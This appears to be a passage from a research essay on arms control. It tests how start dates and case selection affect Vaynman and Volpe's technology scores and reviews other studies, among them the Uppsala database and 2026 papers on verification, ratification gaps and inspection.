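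Start dates matter as much. In their codebook, Vaynman and Volpe tell scorers to check at the end whether defining a technology differently would change its scores. The same check on start dates finds two weak points. The drone case begins in 2001, when the United States first armed one, and Vaynman and Volpe rate drones as distinguishable until 2006. Starting in 2010 instead would change that score from low to high and raise the difference for distinguishability from 27 points to 46. The encryption case could begin in 1977, when the NSA was already trying to restrain research but few businesses wanted the product. Encryption would then score low on value, and the difference for value would fall from 100 points to 75, the same as the difference for falling cost.

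The choice of cases probably matters more than either. Lists of cases seldom include quiet successes. The 1920 treaty on Spitsbergen, for example, forbids using the Arctic islands for warlike purposes and attracts little attention from people who study arms control. Adding a dozen such agreements would lower the overall failure rate and might change the ranking again.

### Other systematic studies

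The largest recent collection of arms control agreements comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database, which goes back to 1817 and has separate datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, their verification measures, and the relationships between them. None of these datasets records whether an agreement achieved its aim, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute the ranking here. Several teams used the data in April 2026 to study how agreements work, and their results mostly suggest political explanations.

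*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how strictly they check compliance. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The 1991 treaty cutting long-range nuclear forces scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Miars and colleagues think that the politics of the negotiations explain such exceptions better than the danger of the weapon does, and that the strictest agreements came from two rivals with equal reason to demand inspections. The scores depend partly on the weights the team chose. Strict checking also does not guarantee that an agreement lasts. The 1987 missile treaty scored 54 but collapsed in 2019, while the Biological Weapons Convention is still in force.

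*Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examines why some governments sign agreements and then do not ratify them. It found no statistically significant link between the gap from signing to ratifying and the number of verification mechanisms, the procedures for disputes, or whether an agreement had two parties or many. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. This is limited evidence against the idea that intrusive inspections put governments off, because the data include only agreements that governments had already negotiated, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the most threatening inspections to stop talks before that point. Sánchez García and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap, though they base this on earlier research and individual cases rather than on their own data.

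The number of parties to an agreement does seem to affect what kind of inspection states choose. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the main predictor of who carried out the inspections was whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. The eight properties account for the number of parties only in that a widely held technology needs more countries to agree.

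The timing of agreements is further evidence that politics affects whether they are verified. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Weapons did not become impossible to inspect within a few years, so the technology can hardly explain the sudden stop. Wan and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the trust and shared sense of danger present around the end of the Cold War. Alternatively, governments may have already dealt with the easier weapons. Wan and colleagues also found that nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements in the database have no oversight.

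*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) is closer in design to the scoring here. It compares successes and failures among 22 agreements between adversaries since the First World War, and tests four conditions: great-power rivalry, limits on national forces, demilitarisation and delegation. Four yes-or-no conditions allow only 16 combinations, so 22 cases can cover a much larger share of them than 14 cases can with eight properties. But none of the four conditions is a property of a weapon, so the study cannot show whether technology mattered.

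Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, considers which new weapons states could still limit by treaty. Hypersonic glide vehicles are promising candidates because inspectors can count them. Cyber weapons are not, which Péczeli attributes to dual use, poor means of verification and a lack of political will. We can't separate the effects of these three causes using this case alone. Missile defences are more informative because interceptors are as countable as glide vehicles, yet Péczeli expects the United States to refuse any numerical limit on them and suggests that it and Russia exchange deployment plans instead. A weapon can therefore be easy to verify and still escape limits because its owner values it too much, which fits value's high ranking here.

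The best way to improve on all these studies would be to have independent scorers add outcomes to the Uppsala database. It has 128 agreements, about nine times the 14 cases here, but they would still provide little evidence about controls on mainly civilian technology, such as the American export limits on encryption and fast computers.
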